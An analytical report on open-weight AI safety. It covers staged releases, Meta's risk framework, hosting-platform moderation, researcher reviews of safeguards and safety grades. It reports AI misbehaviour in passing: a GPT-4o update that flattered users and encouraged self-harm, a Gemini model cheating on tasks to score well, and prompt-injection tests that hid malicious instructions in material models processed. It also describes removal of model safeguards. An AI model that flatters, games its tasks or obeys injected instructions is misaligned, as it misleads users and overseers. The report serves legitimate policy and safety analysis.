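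*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights after the two weeks. It contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch on 17 August by warning about open-weight models with near-state-of-the-art cyber skills.

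On the day of the announcement, Z.ai argued that an open world "must also have an open shield". According to Axios, the company also admitted that it couldn't control how people would use or modify the model once the weights were released. SC Media (2026) reported that copies of GLM-5.3 with the safeguards removed were being offered within weeks.

Staging the release was still better than publishing everything on the first day. The delay was a small burden for Z.ai, and other developers could easily copy it. But judging by the public record, its main benefit was a short head start for some defenders, and there is no evidence that the model people eventually downloaded was any safer.

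### Thinking Machines' path

Two weeks before GLM-5.3 appeared, Thinking Machines Lab, the American company led by Mira Murati, described a more flexible kind of staging in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company recommends that a developer choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. A model might stay at one stage indefinitely, and one held back now could be released later if defences improve.

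Each stage has its own purpose:

- Trusted defenders get to use the model early so that they can find and repair weaknesses. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview.
- Vetted defenders can fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, for example to build a better tool for finding bugs.
- Vetted safety researchers can study the model's internal workings.
- The public can use the model while the developer monitors for misuse, which shows what people may try once the controls are gone.

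Hosted fine-tuning offers much of what people want from open weights. A law firm could adapt a model to its own documents, and the developer could still inspect how the firm used it and revoke access. It is riskier than ordinary access because customers can train the model to cause harm. Thinking Machines sells this service as Tinker, so its safety proposal also suits its business.

The company didn't take Inkling, its first open-weight model, through all these stages. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the full weights were already on Hugging Face on 15 July, the day Inkling became available for fine-tuning on Tinker. The proposal followed on 31 July.

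Thinking Machines' justification is that Inkling was not at the frontier. It gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company also made versions that complied with harmful requests and tested them for dangerous abilities. It concluded that neither Inkling nor its smaller version was likely to add materially to the risk from existing open models.

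That is a sensible amount of checking for a model of this kind, although the post gives conclusions without scores. Deciding whether to release a stronger model will be harder. Thinking Machines admits that its post is "not a complete release standard" and that it hasn't decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or what should stop a release. It promises to publish more detail later, including stop conditions, but for now readers can't tell which models it would refuse to release.

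Thinking Machines suspects that some dangerous abilities appear only when a developer trains for them, although developers often excuse such abilities as an unavoidable result of making a model smarter. GLM-5.3, for example, was trained to find vulnerabilities. A developer worried about hacking could begin by leaving out that training, though its model would then be less useful to defenders.

### Meta's terms for an open release

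Meta's framework is more specific about when a model is too dangerous to publish. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta first rates a model "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical" without counting its safeguards. A "high" rating means releasing the model could "substantially contribute" to a type of catastrophe Meta has defined in advance.

Meta says it will assume that attackers can retrain any model it may release openly. It also promises to train such a model in the dangerous fields itself, to estimate the most an attacker could achieve. This company policy uses the same idea as OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss.

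The cyber test begins with simple hacking puzzles. Meta gives the model ten attempts at each and estimates the chance that at least one succeeds. If that chance reaches 75 per cent in any category of puzzle, Meta provisionally rates the model high and won't release it until it has done harder tests. This trigger is cautious because, if attempts were independent, a model that solved each puzzle on 13 per cent of attempts would reach it.

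A final rating of high requires much more. For example, a model would qualify if it broke into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off any alarms, in at least one of ten attempts, as would an agent that exploited a critical flaw in popular software.

In April 2026, Meta changed the measure for models rated high-risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and for those rated critical from "Stop" to "Develop with mitigations". Meta can now proceed if it can bring the risk down to moderate. It also lowered the bar for a high rating. A model used to qualify only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, but now a substantial contribution is enough. Meta may therefore rate more models as high-risk while having more freedom to release them.

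The change may matter less for open weights than it seems. If Meta assumes that an attacker can retrain the model, its safeguards have to survive retraining, and no known safeguard reliably does. If Meta applied the policy strictly, it still could not publish the weights of a high-risk model. But Meta decides how strictly to apply the policy, and it may consider what an attack would cost and whether the attacker has the other resources needed, such as a laboratory.

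Some of the criteria also suit closed models better than open ones. Meta's example criterion for a model above the moderate level is safe answers to at least 80 per cent of a set of dangerous biology questions, and to at least 40 per cent when testers use known tricks. This test measures refusals, so passing it is little evidence that a downloadable model is safe.

The framework covers only what Meta calls "frontier" models. A model qualifies if Meta expects it to surpass existing models in a dangerous field or to match one that Meta has already found dangerous, or if training it takes at least 10²⁶ computing operations, the figure California used in SB 1047. Muse Glimmer is much weaker than Muse Spark and probably falls outside the framework, which may be why Meta only inferred its cyber rating. Muse Spark Open is a better test of whether Meta does what it promised.

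### Who checks the promises

| Document | Who decides on a release | Role for outsiders | What would stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai and Concordia's framework | The developer | Recommends audits, especially for models that surpass closed ones | Crossing a red line |
| Thinking Machines' proposal | The company | Outside testers, four of them for Inkling | Conditions it has yet to publish |
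| Meta's framework | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Experts "where appropriate" | A high or critical risk that safeguards can't reduce enough |

None of these documents gives an outsider the power to stop a release. Z.ai and Concordia make recommendations to developers in general and don't commit Z.ai to following them. Thinking Machines sets out principles. Meta makes the firmest promises, but its own executives rate the model, judge the safeguards and approve the release, with oversight from its board. Meta can also rewrite the policy, as it did in April.

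Publication is the main check on Meta. The company promises to publish a report on every frontier release, with test results and the reasons for its decision, and to update it when a closed model becomes open. Outsiders can look for mistakes in these reports, but Meta may remove trade secrets, and outsiders usually can't act until after the weights are released. Meta also promises to protect employees who report in good faith that it has broken its own rules, but their reports go to the same two executives and an internal governance team.

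Z.ai and Concordia point to European rules that require providers of the most powerful open models to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. A firm that changes such a model enough can become its legal provider and take on duties of its own. The two organisations leave open who is responsible when someone modifies an open model and causes harm.

### What hosting platforms can do

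Z.ai and Concordia see sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope as the places "where oversight actually happens" after a release. These sites can require people to identify themselves before downloading a model, and can take down altered copies. They could also use technical methods to trace a copy to its original model, though people can defeat these with some effort. The restrictions attached to an original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

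WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models that people had altered with one popular technique to remove refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), an earlier study of 8,608 collections of model files on the site, also found that the number of such models was growing. These counts show how easy the models are to find but not how much harm they do, since some uploads may hardly ever be used.

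Hugging Face's content policy prohibits child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes made without explicit consent, according to jitendra.co, which appears to have republished a WIRED article. Neither ban covers a language model just because it no longer refuses requests. Safety researchers study these models and security teams use them to imitate attackers, which is a reason to tolerate some of them. Hugging Face could still ask people to identify themselves before downloading the most capable ones. That would deter casual users, but not someone willing to find a copy elsewhere.

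The platform has also had trouble enforcing its existing bans. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes an investigation of Spaces, small applications that people run on Hugging Face's website. The investigators examined the most widely used ones and set up some of their own. Of the requests they monitored, 73 per cent were sexual, and 83 per cent of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, which is about 61 per cent of all monitored requests. They also found that 6.7 per cent targeted a minor.

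According to jitendra.co, AI Forensics complains that Hugging Face leaves safeguards to the developers of these applications, most of whom don't add any. Hugging Face did not respond to WIRED's questions about moderation. Spaces should be much easier to police than downloads because they run on Hugging Face's own systems, where the company can block a request or shut down an application. It has no such control once people download a model such as GLM-5.3, which had about 410,000 downloads from the site in one month.

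## How safety researchers judged the offers

AI safety researchers don't seem to have published a detailed assessment of Purple Llama or the AI Alliance's safety work in 2023 or 2024. The early criticism came from a programmer, Simon Willison, who complained that Purple Llama neglected prompt injection, and a journalist, Lazzaro, who asked what the Alliance meant by "open". Safety researchers were already arguing about open weights in general, rather than about these tools. The lack of published assessments doesn't show whether they approved of the tools.

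From 2025 onwards, researchers published broader reviews of how developers can make open-weight models safer. These reviews cover most of what the companies had offered.

### Three reviews of the available safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* appeared in August 2025, after companies released several powerful open-weight models that summer. AISI's safeguards team thought the most important measures were keeping hazardous material out of the training data and running a full-access audit before release, in which testers get the weights and can modify the model. The team described its ratings as best guesses.

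The team wrote that users can easily disable filters, but that filters still protect against accidents and unskilled misuse, and that other developers can build them into their products. It was more critical of training meant to resist tampering. This training targets a more serious danger, but the team said people could still undo it in minutes with a few dozen examples.

Bengio and colleagues reached a similar view in February 2026, in a report that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. They favour several layers of safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses, but they see fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard or monitor an open-weight model. They also say nobody has good evidence of how well the technical measures prevent real-world misuse. For models too weak to be dangerous, they think the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, depending on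 how much risk decision-makers will accept.

They warn that a thief who stole a closed model's weights could strip its safeguards too, and that the stolen model would probably be more capable than any open one. They knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, but some developers had made no public commitment to keep their weights secure.

The longest of these reviews, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), sets out 16 unsolved problems, from filtering data in many languages to tracing altered copies. Co-authors Stephen Casper and Yarin Gal had also written in *Nature* in October 2025 about managing these risks.

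Filters aren't among the 16 problems because the paper includes only safeguards that raise distinct questions for open weights and that users can't trivially switch off. It still says filters can be "very valuable" to release alongside a model, and it calls Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Nvidia's NemoGuard "meaningful contributions".

They also checked what developers say about safety in their technical reports. They took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released a general-purpose language model in 2025, and read the documentation for each one's most popular model:

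| Safety measure | Developers that mention it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing the model after hostile modification | 1 (OpenAI, for gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Tracing copies of the model | 0 |

Even the count of six may be too high, since some of them described later safety training, not the removal of hazardous material from the main training data. Casper and colleagues say the table isn't a scorecard, because a developer may take a measure without writing about it. They chose the models in October 2025, so the table doesn't include Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 or the tests of modified models for Apertus 1.5.

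The researchers think companies have little incentive to make their models harder to misuse, because the developer pays the full cost while most of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers. But businesses do want filters for their own products. This may explain why companies have released so many filters and so few safeguards that resist tampering.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

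The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies and not techniques. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, a panel of seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies on evidence about 37 indicators. The top possible score is 4.3. The first five companies in this table are the ones best known for open weights:

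| Company | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D− | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | C− | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | C− | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C |
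| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D− | D |

One indicator, "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", directly concerns open weights. It is one of nine under current harms, alongside user privacy, military use and several benchmarks. The panel graded each area as a whole, and each expert decided how much each indicator counted, so no company has a separate grade for fine-tuning. Z.ai's C− for current harms, which is higher than Meta's grade, therefore doesn't show that its safeguards survive fine-tuning moderately well or that they are harder to remove than Meta's.

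Mistral, which came last, objects in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build in whatever controls they need. It also argues that letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models are a check on it.

Mistral has a point about fine-tuning, since any developer that publishes weights will struggle on that indicator. But most of the other indicators don't depend on whether the weights are public. The panel failed Mistral on safety frameworks and on governance, and a company can publish a safety plan or protect whistleblowers and still release its weights. Meta has published weights for years and still finished well ahead of xAI.

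A better reason to be careful with the grades is that they depend partly on whether a company answered the institute's own survey and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, neither of which makes a model safer. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. It criticised Z.ai for having no published safety framework, and Z.ai wrote one with Concordia too late to count. But that framework makes recommendations to developers in general, so it might not have changed the grade much.

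### Where researchers disagree

Some people think safeguards that users can remove don't address the main danger. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay on open models, says that built-in guardrails offer "little to no defense" once the weights are public, and that many open developers include few of them. The computer scientist Justin Cappos agrees, and Dario Amodei argues for mandatory testing before release because of a similar worry.

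Özcan and colleagues conclude that a developer should publish a powerful model only when it has credible evidence that it can control the risks, and not because of ideology, precedent or commercial pressure. They don't find it reassuring that nobody has yet caused a catastrophe with an open-weight model, because models are improving quickly and a release can't be undone.

AISI's team, Bengio and his co-authors, and Casper and his co-authors all think removable safeguards are worth having as one layer among several. They accept Cappos's view of what a skilled attacker can do, but they don't think that attacker is the only person who matters.

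Others argue that openness itself makes AI safer. In *Who gets to understand AI*, the non-profit Ai2 gives examples of outside research on its model Olmo 3. Arb Research and several universities used the model to show that models can appear to improve because their training data contains paraphrased copies of test questions. This finding is useful to anyone who relies on safety benchmarks, since a model could appear safer in the same way.

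However, the researchers needed Olmo's training data and copies of the model saved during training, which most open-weight developers don't publish. The example is a good argument for fully open models but a weaker one for releases like Llama or GLM. Weights alone do allow some research. Casper and colleagues cite independent safety studies of DeepSeek R1, and outsiders were able to challenge the results of *Deep Ignorance* because its models were public. But some major open-weight developers put unnecessary legal or technical obstacles in the way of researchers who test their safeguards in good faith.

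A developer could also give vetted researchers access to a model's internal workings without publishing the model, as Thinking Machines proposes. That would allow much of the same research, but the developer would choose the researchers, and Mistral objects to developers having that choice.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that the benefits of publishing open-weight models would outweigh the harms even if the models could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It gives a very uncertain guess that publishing such models would cause perhaps 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, but argues that open weights would also reduce later risks, above all the risk of losing control of AI.

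If losing control would kill all eight billion people alive, then 100,000 deaths are equivalent to a 1 in 80,000 chance of it. Open weights would only have to lower the probability by that much to offset each year of such deaths, but if they raised it by the same amount, they would double the expected loss. Whether they save lives overall therefore depends almost entirely on whether they make loss of control more or less likely, and there is very little evidence on that. Z.ai and Concordia found no substantial evidence that open release increases the risk, but that isn't evidence that it reduces it.

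*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, takes a position in between. Its author doesn't think anyone, including the closed companies, knows how to align AI yet. If those companies solved the problem, their lead of about six months would give them time to warn people and prepare before an equally capable open model became dangerous. That lead may not help much in biology, where defenders could need years.

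Gomes wants to put the safeguard in the chips instead. Hardware could verify which models people train and run, and limit large unverified jobs, while the weights stayed public. He admits that no single measure addresses every threat. His own evidence also suggests that people could remove a model's refusals on chips without these checks, because doing so takes very little computing and small models already run on ordinary computers.

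### Does being removable make a safeguard worthless?

People often move straight from "it can be removed" to "it is worthless". The argument needs several premises to work:

1. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguard.
2. The people who would do harm will remove it.
3. The model then lets them do harm that they couldn't have done otherwise.
4. The safeguard has no other use.

Users can remove filters and trained-in refusals from open-weight models. Filtering the training data is a partial exception, but Casper and colleagues aren't sure how much of an obstacle it is, since even thousands of steps of further training may cost only tens of dollars.

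It is less clear whether people who intend harm will remove a safeguard. Bengio and colleagues say many users lack the skill or the incentive. Skill matters less than it once did, because people share copies with the safeguards already removed. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, Casper counts about 7,000 models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed.

Terrorists and governments aren't the only ones who go to the trouble of getting around safeguards; people who aren't planning a catastrophe do too. According to research that Casper and colleagues cite, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

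A safeguard that some people can get around is more useful against some harms than others. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model and a safeguard deters 900 of them. If each would have harassed a different person, the safeguard protects 900 people. But one person is enough to start a pandemic, and the few with the patience and laboratory skill to do it are probably among the 100 who weren't deterred, so the safeguard is nearly useless against that harm.

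Many releases add little marginal risk, so the premise about new harm fails for them. Their safeguards are still weak, but that is no reason to oppose these releases. The premise is much stronger for a model like GLM-5.3, which was clearly better at developing attacks than earlier open models.

Safeguards do have uses besides stopping attackers, because a lot of harm involves no attacker. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's closed GPT-4o model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI responded by going back to an earlier version. Nobody could do that for every copy of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If an open model had the same fault, a company using it in a product could at least filter out replies about self-harm while looking for a replacement.

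Companies that use open models seem to need this sort of help. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports on tests that the safety company Gray Swan published in December 2026. The testers hid malicious instructions in material that each model had to process. Given 15 attempts, they succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the most vulnerable model, and 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon.

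Closed models weren't always better. When Gray Swan measured how often models cheated to get a good score on a task, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8 per cent of the time. But open models were generally easier to manipulate. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist and one of Casper's co-authors, says that a firm hosting an open model itself wants to know that "by default, it has reasonable alignment built in". Such a firm doesn't want to remove the safeguards, so it hardly matters to it that someone else could remove them.

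The tools help only if the firm deploying the model uses them. Gomes notes that under the EU's revised product liability rules, a firm that deploys a modified model can be liable for harm the model causes. That gives firms a reason to run a free filter.

The argument is therefore strong when a determined person wants to cause mass harm with a model that adds to what is already available, and weak in most other cases. A developer should still publish filters and train its model to refuse, but it shouldn't count either measure when deciding whether a model is too dangerous to publish.

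### Where researchers and developers have worked together

Despite the dispute, many safety researchers and open developers work together. AISI carried out the *Deep Ignorance* research with EleutherAI, which builds open models. OpenAI asked METR to review its worst-case test of gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines gave FAR.AI and Apollo Research early access to Inkling. Gray Swan developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model did badly in the tests of hidden instructions. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

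People from both sides have also written some of the main criticism together. Casper and colleagues include researchers from AISI, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, and Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a founding member of the AI Alliance. Their paper builds on an earlier survey of open-model safeguards by François, the president of ROOST, and her co-authors. Meta, IBM and Hugging Face were among the companies that reviewed the report by Bengio and colleagues, but the writing team kept control of the content.

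These collaborations have mostly produced research and tests, and none of them gave the outside experts the power to stop a release.

### Were the toolkits public relations?

The harshest charge is that companies released safety tools to improve their image and avoid regulation. Transformer came close to saying this when it called Meta's safeguards "an elaborate fiction". Casper and colleagues tell researchers to watch for "safety washing", where a company makes its work look more relevant to safety than it is, and "openness washing", where it claims to be more open than it is. They don't accuse any particular company of either.

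The evidence for the charge is strongest against Meta, which advertised an optional download as a layer of safety and, as far as FAR.AI knew, hadn't tested Llama with the safeguards removed. Özcan and colleagues add that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework, which didn't require it to publish one. The AI Alliance's lobbying against SB 1047 also supports the charge.

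Meta's openness had limits too. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that Meta and DeepSeek were among the open developers with low scores in the 2025 edition of an index from Stanford and other universities, which measures how much AI companies disclose about their main models. The researchers concluded that publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee transparency. The Future of Life Institute also criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn what happens inside the company.

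There is also good evidence against the charge. Llama Guard does what Meta said it would do, though imperfectly, and FAR.AI's researchers thought it good enough to use in the study that criticised Meta's testing. Building the tool and publishing its method, test results and known weaknesses took much more work than Meta needed to do if it only wanted good publicity.

IBM, the Alliance's other founder, makes the charge hard to apply to the whole industry. It scored 95 out of 100 on the transparency index, when the average that year was 40. Of the ten developers that Casper and colleagues examined, only IBM devoted a whole section of its documentation to selecting training data for safety. The index measures disclosure, not safety, but a company using a toolkit to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to disclose so much.

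Closed companies face similar complaints. The Future of Life Institute says the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI make reassuring public statements that don't match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. So if the toolkits were partly public relations, that isn't unique to open developers.

It is easier to judge whether a company overstated what its tools could do than why it released them. Outsiders can't know the companies' reasons exactly, and there were probably several. A tool released for publicity can also be useful. Meta overstated what its tools could do when it relied on other people's filters to deal with malicious requests that Llama 3 would answer. OpenAI offers a filter too, but its case for releasing gpt-oss didn't depend on one.
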